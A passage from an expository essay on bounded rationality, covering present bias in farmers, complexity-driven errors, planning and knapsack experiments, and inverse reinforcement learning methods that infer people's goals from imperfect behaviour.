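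J-PAL describes the farmers' trouble as a savings problem, which is slightly broader than present bias. A perfectly patient farmer might also want to turn his cash into fertiliser quickly if relatives are likely to ask him for money, or if he has nowhere safe to keep it. In either case he reasons soundly and wants the larger harvest, but lacks a way to hold on to the money.

Duflo and colleagues report that Frank Ellis and Jeffrey Sachs argued for subsidising fertiliser on the grounds that it greatly increases yields in test plots. A half-price subsidy would get the farmer in the table to buy fertiliser, but it would also affect a patient neighbour who already buys one bag. Suppose a second bag would add only $8 to the neighbour's harvest. He sensibly doesn't buy it at the full price of $10, but he does at $5, and the public pays the other $5 for a bag that is worth less than it costs. Free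 delivery after the harvest wouldn't lead him to buy it, because he would still have to pay $10. Duflo and colleagues calculated from their model that small, early, time-limited discounts leave farmers better off than either heavy subsidies or no policy at all. They didn't observe that ranking directly, and it depends on how many farmers are present-biased.

So bounded rationality, in the sense of limited reasoning, does not explain these farmers' behavior well. It still plays a part in the delay, because a farmer who knew exactly how impatient he would be in March would not have put off buying. Salamon's trouble with exercise is similar.

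### Mistakes that look like impatience

Some of what economists measure as present bias may come from difficult arithmetic. Economists commonly measure impatience by asking people how much a delayed payment is worth to them today. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) also gave people problems with the same arithmetic but no delay. Participants had to say how much a sum of money was worth after it shrank by a fixed percentage several times, knowing that payment would be immediate.

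Most people can't work out in their heads how much of $100 is left after it shrinks by 4% twelve times, and those who guess may give answers that are too close to the middle.

| Number of 4% cuts | Correct value | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $96 | $90 |
| 12 | $61 | $70 |

If each cut were a month's delay, an economist who mistook her guesses for preferences would conclude that she discounts the first month by 10% and each later month by only about 2.3%. A present-biased person would show the same pattern, but no money is delayed here, so impatience can't explain her guesses. Enke and his colleagues found the usual signs of extreme short-run impatience in problems like this, and people's errors on these problems strongly predicted how they chose between real payments at different dates.

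The method has drawn criticism in research on risky choices. Oprea (2024) used similar problems to argue that people's odd choices between gambles mostly reflect complexity rather than attitudes to risk. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied that the result depended heavily on participants who had misunderstood the task, since someone who mistakes a guaranteed payment for a gamble will treat it like one. The same criticism applies to the experiments on delay, although people who misunderstand an experiment may also misunderstand a pension leaflet.

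"Complexity" could also become as flexible an explanation as Becker's hidden costs. In *Cognitive turn*, a review of research on how people process information, Enke says economists still need a unified model of the different ways people simplify problems.

A farmer who treats a $16 gain in his harvest as worth $8 may be impatient, or he may underestimate how much the fertiliser will add. Showing him the calculation would help only if he had underestimated the gain. An offer that commits him early should appeal more to a farmer who wants the fertiliser now but doubts he will still choose to buy it later. The farmers' choice to buy in advance therefore fits a lack of self-control better than a miscalculation, since a farmer who merely underestimated the gain would have no reason to restrict his later choices.

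Nobody can yet say the same of the pension workers, because the survey gave them an explanation but no way to commit. An experimenter could give one group the explanation, another a form that signs them up from next month unless they cancel, and a third both. If the form worked much better for workers who had shown they understood the match than for those who hadn't, procrastination would be the likelier cause. If it worked equally well for everyone, we would learn little, because signing people up automatically helps those who are confused as much as those who procrastinate.

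## Whether people do as well as their limits allow

An employee who picks a dominated health plan does worse than a perfect reasoner would. She may still have done as well as she could, given what she knew about insurance and the ten minutes she had before the deadline. The gap between her choice and a perfect reasoner's is therefore different from the gap between her choice and the best one she could have made with her own abilities.

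The answers can be very different, as the tenant's case shows. A perfect reasoner would compare the prices and read every clause without using any time, and would gain $800 on average. The tenant does best to compare only the prices, which leaves her $540 better off once her time is counted. If she does that, she is $260 short of perfect reasoning but has done as well as she could. If she renews without thinking about it, she is $800 short of perfect reasoning and $540 short of her own best.

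### Armstrong's two measures

People's distance from perfect reasoning can also look huge or tiny, depending on how it is measured. Armstrong claims that people do barely better than random agents. He imagines a score, V, that covers everything people want, including wealth, security, friends and good experiences. An agent who acts at random gets 0 and one with unlimited reasoning gets 1. The unlimited agent could cure diseases, run a media campaign to make herself popular, or program a superintelligence to pursue V for her. Armstrong suggests that an ordinary person would score perhaps 1/10^100 or even less. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured V for anyone.

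Armstrong's other measure is how narrow a range of outcomes people manage to hit. Suppose that reaching a door takes twenty steps, and that a person can make the right or wrong move at each one. Someone who chose at random would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. Each halving of the possible outcomes counts as one bit, so walking to the door is worth twenty bits. Armstrong says at least twenty, because real walking involves many more actions, and he thinks a day's walking, eating and talking adds up to thousands of bits. Seventeen walks to the door are enough to pick out one outcome in 10^100, so people look extremely rational by this measure.

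However, reaching a goal that takes great precision is worth little if it is the wrong goal. Someone who trains for years for a badly paid trade also makes many precise movements. Armstrong concludes that there is no simple measure of how rational people are, and that anyone who asks has to specify what they are comparing people with and how they are scoring them.

Neither measure considers what people could have done with the brains they have. One reader objected that nobody can be more rational than her abilities allow. A man who meets a lion isn't irrational for failing to fly away, though he might be irrational if he went into the forest without a gun. The reply was that any error can be excused by saying that people were rational "within the limits of their intelligence". This is a serious problem unless researchers can identify the limits without inferring them from the errors, which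 is easiest when they set some of the limits themselves.

### Looking before moving

Lieder, Griffiths and five colleagues took this approach in four online experiments on planning, published in 2022. In the first, 95 people guided a cartoon spider across a web, making three moves in each round. Each circle on the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and all four values were equally likely. To see a circle's value before moving, players had to click on it and then wait three seconds before they could click again. They could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. Each click stood for thinking about one future step, so the researchers could watch people plan.

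A computer calculated the highest average score possible with a given average number of clicks. Players scored 0.92 points per round less than this, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random, which put them about 84% of the way from random clicking to the best possible clicking. Two points were worth a cent, so over 25 rounds the shortfall cost each player about 12 cents.

But this comparison takes the number of clicks as given. A player who made one well-chosen click per round would get a perfect score by this standard, even if several more clicks would have been worth the wait. The result is therefore evidence that people thought about the right things, but it doesn't show whether they thought for long enough.

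The next experiment, with 298 people, varied where the largest gains and losses could appear. When they could appear only on the first circle of each path, the best strategy was to check all the first circles. When they could appear only on the last, it was best to follow one path to its end before looking at another. When they could appear anywhere, it was best to follow whichever path looked most promising so far. People changed their strategy to suit each case, so they were not following a single fixed rule.

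In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any circle they liked. When the largest values were at the ends of the paths, people's most common first click was on an end circle. When large values were equally likely everywhere, 92% of the time people looked at a circle only after looking at the one before it, compared with 76% under the best strategy. This habit lowered their scores only slightly, because a player who always looks forwards can score almost as well as one using the best strategy. In a final experiment, 93 people planned road trips and looked up hotel prices. They showed the same habit, but broke it more often when doing so was more useful.

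Overall, a model of the best strategy predicted people's behaviour better than flexible combinations of simpler rules in seven of the eight settings. The evidence for individuals is less clear. In the first experiment, the best strategy fitted 45 players best, but a simpler rule of following the most promising path fitted another 41 better. The simpler rule also scored almost as well, so players had little reason to prefer the best strategy.

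These experiments show that people can plan very efficiently in favourable conditions. The web showed every route, the values stayed visible once a player revealed them, and players learned their score within seconds. Lieder's team say it is unclear whether people would plan as well in more complex situations that strain their memory. Salamon's trainees have no map of possible careers, and don't find out for years how well they chose.

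### Filling a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, a person has to choose the most valuable set of items that doesn't exceed a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms and there are four items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 6 kg | $66 | $11 |
| Stove | 5 kg | $50 | $10 |
| Radio | 5 kg | $45 | $9 |
| Boots | 4 kg | $28 | $7 |

An obvious method is to pack the items with the highest value per kilogram first. The tent goes in first, the stove and the radio no longer fit, and the boots use up the remaining weight, for a total value of $94. The best choice is the stove and the radio, which are worth $95. Someone who has packed the tent and the boots can't get there by swapping one item for another, because she has to take both out. Four items have 16 possible sets to check, but each extra item doubles the number, so twelve items have 4,096 sets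 and sixty have more than 10^18.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Participants packed and unpacked items on a screen that added up the weights and values, and earned up to $4 per attempt depending on the value they reached.

Participants found the best set in only 37% of attempts. Yet their knapsacks averaged 97.4% of the maximum value, compared with 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random, which put them 82% of the way from random filling to the best possible value. As with Armstrong's measures, the same behaviour looks poor or impressive depending on the score. Value is the fairer score here because participants were paid for it, and an average shortfall of 2.6% would have cost them only about ten cents per attempt.

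*Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review, explains why limited time and memory should make people less able to solve problems that demand more computation. Murawski and Bossaerts found this pattern. People tended to pack the items worth most per kilogram first and then look for improvements. They succeeded less often when they had to choose more items by trial and error before packing by value per kilogram could complete the best solution. In the example, they would have to choose only the stove this way, because the method then adds the radio. People also rarely removed items they had packed early, even when those items were wrong.

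This is good evidence that limited reasoning causes the mistakes, but it doesn't show that people used their limited reasoning well. For each of the eight problems, at least one participant found the best set quickly. The others might have found it too with a better method, though with twenty people trying different sets, someone was also likely to find it by luck.

The participants also searched for longer than seemed useful. They spent nearly three minutes on an average attempt, although the average gain from further changes had fallen to zero well before that. Murawski and Bossaerts see this as evidence against the theory that people stop when more effort isn't worthwhile. They also think it counts against satisficing, because people with impossibly high standards would have used all the time allowed, and the participants hardly ever did.

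But participants could not see that the average gain had fallen to zero. Nearly a third of those who found the best set on their first attempt failed to find it on their second, so they probably hadn't known it was the best. Searching for another minute or two with nothing else to do was at most a small mistake. The London commuters did the opposite before the Underground strike and searched too little. People may search hard when somebody gives them a puzzle and pays them to solve it, but not in ordinary life, where nobody tells them there is anything to solve.

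### Getting better with practice

Another way to test whether people make full use of their abilities is to see how much they improve with practice. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

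The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, searches ahead along the most promising lines of play, and skips some patterns at random to simulate inattention. This let them estimate how far ahead each player planned and how much she overlooked.

Thirty people who played five sessions against computer opponents improved by about 90 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of games against their former selves if a draw counts as half a win. The researchers attribute about 36 of these points to planning further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. Players moved faster in later sessions, so they didn't improve by taking more time. A sample of 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app showed similar changes and also became better at judging positions.

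Whether the players were doing as well as they could at the start depends on what counts as a limit. If the brain is the only limit, they could have done better, because they played better with the same brains a few sessions later. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's standard, which compares all the programs a machine could run. If lack of experience also counts as a limit, a beginner may have been doing as well as anyone could with so little practice. The same question arises about the Go professionals who improved once they could study with superhuman programs.

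In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in a long debate about whether experts mostly recognise patterns or look further ahead. Van Opheusden's team think the two skills may be connected, because better players were also better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory, and recognising patterns faster would leave more time for looking ahead.

However, when van Opheusden and colleagues gave another thirty people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead. *Not so smart?* used knapsack problems to test so-called smart drugs, and similarly found that the drugs made people put in more effort, but of lower quality. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who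 think for longer are using their minds better.

### A cost to fit every choice

Everyone could see how the spider experiments limited people's looking, but outside the laboratory researchers have to infer most limits. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, a psychologist at Georgia Tech shares Bates and colleagues' worry that inferring limits makes it too easy to find ones under which people's behaviour looks close to optimal.

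Suppose a job seeker decides in advance how many offers between $40,000 and $60,000 to collect. Whatever number she chooses, some cost of collecting each offer would make it the best number.

| Offers she collects | Cost per offer that would make this the best number |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3,333 to $10,000 |
| 2 | $1,667 to $3,333 |
| 5 | $476 to $667 |
| 9 | $182 to $222 |
| 20 | $43 to $48 |

A researcher who works out the cost from the number of offers can never find that she collected too few.

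Even with more detailed data, different explanations can fit the same choices. The Georgia Tech commentary gives the example that people tend to make too little use of probabilities they are told. They may have a distorted idea of the probabilities and make the best decision given that idea, or they may have a fairly accurate idea and decide poorly. The psychologist adds that nobody could calculate the truly best way of thinking, because this would require describing every environment that shaped a person's mind, including those her ancestors lived in.

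Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this in their reply. They treat optimality as a working assumption that helps researchers choose among endless possible accounts of how the mind works. The method's successes can show that the assumption is useful but not that it is true. They also agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational. This is a good defence of the method, but it gives up any claim that the method can show that people do as well as their limits allow.

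Lieder and Griffiths also argue that individual mistakes can't refute the theory, because a good way of thinking only has to work well on average. For example, human memory may be bad at ten-digit numbers because it evolved for finding one's way and dealing with other people. This is reasonable, but it gives researchers another assumption to adjust. If trainees choose careers badly, a defender can say that human thinking evolved before there were careers to choose. They also concede that researchers may be more likely to publish analyses in which people turn out to be roughly rational, though they have seen no evidence of this.

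Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends optimal models for a different reason in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*. He argues that they are useful because people's departures from them can reveal limits nobody knew about. He compares this to research on gravity, where differences between predicted and observed orbits became evidence about what else was affecting the planets. Astronomers found Neptune this way, after Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

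The spider players' habit of looking forwards might similarly show that people find it hard to think about later steps before earlier ones. But astronomers could check for Neptune with a telescope, and psychologists would need a comparable check, such as timing how long people take to think forwards and backwards in a different task. Without one, the supposed limit could just redescribe the mistake without explaining it.

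### What a fair test would fix in advance

For a fair test, researchers would have to say before seeing the results what people are trying to achieve, which mental steps they can take, how much time or effort each step requires, and what situations their way of thinking has to suit. They should also say how close to the best possible performance counts as close enough, and name a rival explanation.

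The job seeker could then prove the theory wrong. If she collects nine offers, the theory implies that each costs her between $182 and $222. Suppose she then searches in a trade where salaries span a $40,000 range instead of $20,000, and each offer takes the same work to obtain. At the same cost per offer, she should collect between 12 and 14. If she collects nine again, the result favours the rival explanation, that she follows a fixed rule. A defender could still say that her cost had doubled, but would need evidence besides the nine offers.

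The spider experiments meet much of this standard. The researchers set the rewards, told players the odds, registered their main analyses in advance and tested each model on rounds they hadn't used to fit it. However, they used each player's clicks to estimate how many points that player would give up to avoid a click, and they added a preference for looking forwards to their models because players showed one. They could instead ask players beforehand how many points they would give up to avoid a three-second wait, and use the answers to predict how often each player will click.

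That would test whether people think for long enough about routes they can see, but not whether they look for new ones. To test that as well, researchers could hide some routes until a player pressed a key to search for more, with a known delay and chance of success. Players who searched too rarely would be making the mistake that Salamon describes. Since the researchers would have set the delay and the odds, anyone defending the view that people do as well as their limits allow would have to explain what else discouraged players from pressing the key.

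## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

The researchers who ran the spider experiments knew what the players wanted, because they paid them for points. Outside a laboratory, an observer usually has to infer what people want from what they do, and their mistakes make this harder. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They hope machines can learn what people want by watching them, since people find it hard to write down exactly what they want.

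### From actions to goals

A reward function gives a number for how much a person values each outcome. A planner is the procedure, good or bad, that turns her reward function into a policy. To infer her goals, an observer first assigns a probability to each goal she might have. He then assumes a planner and works out, for each goal, how probable her actions would be if she had that goal and planned that way. Finally, he applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's starting probability by the probability of her actions under that goal and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

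The answer depends heavily on the planner. If the observer assumes a perfect planner, a single wrong turn permanently rules out the woman's true goal. Researchers therefore usually assume that people make random errors, with better actions exponentially more likely. This is Ortega and Braun's formula with every action equally likely by default, and β now stands for how reliably someone picks better actions. If β is 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

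The rule suits people whose mistakes are independent of one another, but it can go badly wrong when someone repeats the same mistake. Suppose a woman can travel to work by bus, which is faster, or by train, which is more comfortable. The observer thinks she is equally likely to care mainly about speed or comfort. The option that better serves what she cares about is worth 2 to her, and the other is worth 1. Under the rule, with a β of 1, she would take the better option 73% of the time.

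In fact she wants speed, but a misleading map has convinced her that the train is faster, so she takes it every morning. The table shows the probability the observer assigns to her wanting speed. In the last column, he allows a 20% chance that someone who wants speed has the two journey times reversed.

| Mornings on the train | Assuming only random errors | Allowing for the false belief |
|---|---|---|
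| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 33% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 17% |

A commuter who wants the fastest trip might take the train ten mornings in a row because of a single mistake, the belief that it is faster than the bus. An observer who assumes that errors are random would have to explain her choices as ten separate slips, which is very unlikely, so the longer he watches, the surer he becomes that she chose the train for comfort. If he allows for a false belief, he still thinks comfort is likelier, but the probability he gives to her wanting speed never falls below one in six. He also has a reason to tell her the journey times and see whether she changes to the bus.

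The 20% had to come from a source other than her journeys, because a comfortable traveller and a misinformed one behave the same way in this case. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general theorem about this difficulty.

### False beliefs and temptation

Between 2015 and 2023, several groups built planners that make more realistic mistakes and tested them mostly in small artificial worlds. In an early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman were worried about cases such as a woman who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A program that assumes her errors are random might predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values.

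Their planner can have false beliefs and a present bias like the Kenyan farmers'. A planner with this bias divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1 and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 24. One doughnut shop is two steps from where she starts. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the shortest path to it passes a second doughnut shop after three steps.

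| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/3 = 3.3 | 24/6 = 4.0 |
| At the door of the second doughnut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 24/3 = 8.0 |

Alice sets out for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. If she had wanted one all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop. An observer who assumes that she plans like this can infer that the café is worth more than 20 to her, because she set out for it, and less than 30, because she stopped at the second shop. He concludes that she values the café two to three times as much as the doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a slightly longer route that avoids the second shop.

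The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, and calculates how well each fits the route. Several combinations often fit. For instance, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues then compared the program's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who were not given this background, wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into four main types. For each route, the program and the people agreed on the three likeliest types. With only four types, the chance of such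 agreement on any one route is one in four.

In a third test, 50 people saw an imaginary person eat doughnuts on two trips and go to the café on one. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A version of the program that did not account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. The human majority was too small to rule out an even split, so this is only modest evidence that people consider more than how often someone chooses each option. Because the person was imaginary, the test could show only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not whether they would be correct for a real person.

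### Plans that fail halfway

Alice knows the way to the café but gives in to temptation, while other people fail because they haven't thought far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. The paper uses a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door and then disappear.

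Each time the agent plans, the model draws a random limit on how many positions the agent may examine. Middling limits are the most common. The agent searches outwards from where it stands, choosing positions partly at random but favouring those that seem close to the gem. When it reaches the limit, it follows the path to the last position it examined, and plans again when the path ends or something unexpected happens. Because its estimate of distance ignores doors, it may use its only key to get closer to a gem and then find a second locked door behind the first.

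The observer's program runs this process in reverse:

1. It starts with a collection of guesses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When the agent moves, the program extends only those plans that have run out, by simulating a little more of the agent's planning.
3. It gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move and less to the others.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It may also bring back a discarded goal that the agent now seems to be approaching, or rework a plan from the point where it stopped matching the agent's moves.

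The total weight on each goal gives its probability. The program never has to solve the whole maze for every gem, which saves a great deal of computing.

In one test, the agent wants the blue gem and needs two more keys to reach it, but it uses its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. The program settles on the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens that door. Random error explains this mistake poorly. If wasting the key is ten units worse than the best move, a β of 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely than the best move. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead could easily make the mistake.

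Tan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the agent's goal at several points on ten routes, six of which included detours or failures. The correlation between the program's probabilities and the people's average guesses was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a program that assumed random errors. The sample was very small, but the difference was large.

The researchers also measured how often each program ranked the true goal first after receiving three quarters of the agent's actions. The last column gives results for a random-error program that received the agent's routes in advance, which made its calculations much easier.

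| Task | Possible goals | Plan and replan | Random error | Random error, routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary random-error program did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks. Tan and colleagues attribute its poor results largely to unfinished calculations. Given the routes in advance, it did slightly better than the new program on every task. So the accuracy figures mainly show that the new method needs less computing, and the comparison with human guesses is better evidence for its account of mistakes. The new program also did fairly well on routes that five real people produced, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time for gems and 73% for words.

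The researchers hoped that machines would eventually understand how people fail at their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". Mowshowitz made the same objection to Hanson and Caplan.

### Misspellings and slips

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake to this model. At any step, the agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, and it may also do something it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

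In one example of a confused goal, an agent trying to spell "pear" with lettered blocks stacked them as "paer". People watching recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and the extended model also inferred "pear". A random-error model favoured "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear". Similarly, when an agent used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem, people became confident that it had wanted that gem. The random-error model increasingly favoured the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

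The researchers analysed the guesses of 18 people who watched gem collectors and 27 who watched spellers. The full model's probabilities correlated with the average guesses at 0.87 and 0.86, respectively. But simpler models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model when the gem collector's only mistakes were slips, and the random-error model did well on planning mistakes that took only a move or two to undo. The researchers designed the mistakes to resemble the types in their model, so the experiments don't show how common each type is in ordinary life.

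People could infer someone's goal without noticing that the person had made a mistake. When the researchers asked afterwards, 81% of participants had detected a mistake in the gem task where there was one, and 70% had in the spelling task, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### How much thinking someone does

The random-error rule doesn't account for how hard an action is to find, which was also its weakness in the example of the locked box. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and takes the orange star when the route to it is easy to find. In another maze, the route is equally long but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. A random-error model can't explain the change. A limit on how far ahead the agent can search would explain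 it, and an observer who knows the limit could help by telling the agent which way to turn first.

Their method estimates this limit along with the agent's goals. It uses search procedures that can stop at any time and still give a usable answer. A single long run shows what the agent would choose after each step of thinking, so the observer can see which number of steps best matches the agent's actual choices.

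Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a random-error model. They suspect that the remaining errors came entirely from wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. So even with data made to fit it, the method estimated how far ahead the agents looked more accurately than how much they valued each exit.

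The researchers also applied the method to about 75,000 moves from human chess games. It estimated, plausibly, that people searched more when they were stronger players, faced stronger opponents or had more time. But it predicted only 44.2% of moves, while an established rival method predicted about 43.8%. The researchers also assumed that every player wanted to win, so the results show that knowing someone's goal can help reveal their limits, but don't show that an observer can discover both at once.

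In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method estimated that the weakest pairs used words literally. The stronger pairs seemed to choose words partly by considering how the listener would take them. Again the estimates made sense, but the method's predictions were no better than those of simpler models.

### Watching someone learn

All these models assume a person's abilities stay the same while the observer watches. If she is still learning, her early actions may be poor evidence of what she wants, but the way her behavior changes can be very informative. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a machine with two buttons, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the machine is so unreliable that each button produces each fruit half the time, someone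 who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so an observer can't infer from her choice which fruit she wants.

Now suppose she doesn't know how the machine works and learns only from what comes out. She presses the first button and gets an apple. If a fruit she likes is worth 1 to her, one she dislikes is worth −1, and β is 2, she will press the same button again with 88% probability if she likes apples and 12% if she prefers bananas. An observer who sees her press it again can go from 50% to 88% confidence that she likes apples, even though her theory of the machine is mistaken.

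In simulations on a small grid, learners revealed more about their goals than experienced agents did when both made many random errors, but less when both made few. This advantage depends on the observer knowing that the agent is learning. Giles and Chan gave their observer 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for an experienced agent, or the reverse, 181 demonstrations barely raised that probability. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually did less harm. The learners were all simulated, but the result supports the common precaution of letting people practise before recording what they do.

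In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues still described the usual assumption of near-optimal behaviour as a big limitation. They asked what an observer can be sure of learning from someone who improves with experience, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best.

They first assume only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what she likes best by predicting at each step that she prefers whatever she chose last. His total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds hers by at most the value of about one choice. But he may never learn how much she likes anything else. A viewer who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and one who can't stand comedies may both end up watching only thrillers.

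An observer can learn more about a person's tastes if she keeps making random errors of the usual kind while her own estimates of those tastes become accurate. If β, which measures how consistently she picks the option she rates higher, is 1 and she picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, thrillers must be worth one unit more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if β is known and the scale of her rewards is fixed. So random errors can help the observer if they really are random and he has the right formula for them.

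However, both results assume that the learner eventually discovers what serves her best. That assumption is reasonable for someone who watches a film every evening, but not for Salamon's trainees, who choose a career once, or for the London commuters, who took the same route every morning and never tried another.

### The cost of assuming the wrong mistakes

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping is all she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will conclude that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

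The researchers simulated this kind of error by giving a human and a robot different lists of possible routes across a grid. The typical error did no harm, because the robot's beliefs changed too little to affect what it did. When the best route was on both lists and one list contained the other, errors were as likely to help as to harm. The worst results came when the best route was missing from the human's list and each list contained routes that the other lacked. In extreme cases, the robot took the human's choice to be the worst possible and concluded that she wanted the opposite of what she actually wanted.

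In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, even a tiny inaccuracy in an observer's model of human error can lead to a hugely wrong estimate of what someone wants. But their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees, and they think this is unlikely in practice.

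They also prove a more encouraging result. It requires, roughly, that a person never becomes less inclined to choose an option when it becomes more valuable to her, which can fail to hold even in simple navigation problems. When the condition holds, the average squared error in the estimated rewards is at most a fixed multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real behaviour and the behaviour the observer assumed. Small errors in the model also did little harm in their experiments, which included people playing a game of landing a spacecraft.

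This is reassuring only if the observer's model is nearly right. The observer expects a commuter who wants speed to take the train 27% of the time, but the commuter who believes that the train is faster takes it 73% of the time. If she took it 30% of the time, the divergence from the observer's prediction would be nearly 200 times smaller. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the observer draws wrong conclusions. They stress that the real relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any of those models.

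## Whether behaviour alone can separate wants from mistakes

Goal-inference programs start from an assumption about how people make mistakes, and if it is wrong, their conclusions can be badly wrong too. More data may not be enough to learn both the mistakes and the goals. To examine this, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real observers know much less, and he thinks it is still wide open.

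The table would contain the result of every experiment anyone could run on her behaviour. If she is one of Salamon's trainees, it would show what she would do if a friend mentioned salary tables, or if a gunman ordered her to find a better career. So if the table isn't enough to separate her wants from her mistakes, no further experiment on her behaviour would be.

### Why the model of mistakes matters so much

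An observer who only wants to predict or imitate someone needs only a table of what she would do in each situation. An observer who wants to help her needs more. Suppose a tenant overpays $600 a year for home insurance. If he follows the table, he will renew the policy for her. To do better than she does, he has to depart from the table somewhere, and he needs a model of her mistakes to know where. He should switch companies for her if he counts the renewal as a mistake, but not if he counts it as a preference for avoiding hassle.

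He can't choose between these models by their accuracy, because both predict that she will renew. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He expects that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals will be no easier than describing everything they do. He thinks simple models of error have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably won't be for designing a city or running a company.

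### Several readings of one tenant

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this worry. They describe a person as a planner plus a reward function, and assume an observer knows the person's policy perfectly. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line, because one possible planner produces the policy regardless of the reward.

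Suppose the tenant's policy covers only two situations. She renews when the renewal letter arrives and switches when a friend mentions a cheaper company. The table shows three ways to explain this behaviour.

| How she plans | Reward for what she does in each situation | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly: she takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perversely: she takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
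| Without regard to reward: she always follows this policy | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, she likes renewing when a letter comes and likes switching when a friend speaks up. In the middle row, she hates both and always does what she hates most. In the bottom row, she wants nothing at all. Most people would say she wants to save money and hadn't heard of the cheaper company. The opposite reading is that she wants to waste money and, of the options she has noticed, picks the one that wastes the least. All five readings predict the same behaviour.

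Armstrong gave a similar example when discussing an earlier version of the argument. A chess program that avoids giving up its bishops may have the goal of keeping them, or may have the goal of winning but overvalue bishops because of a programming fault.

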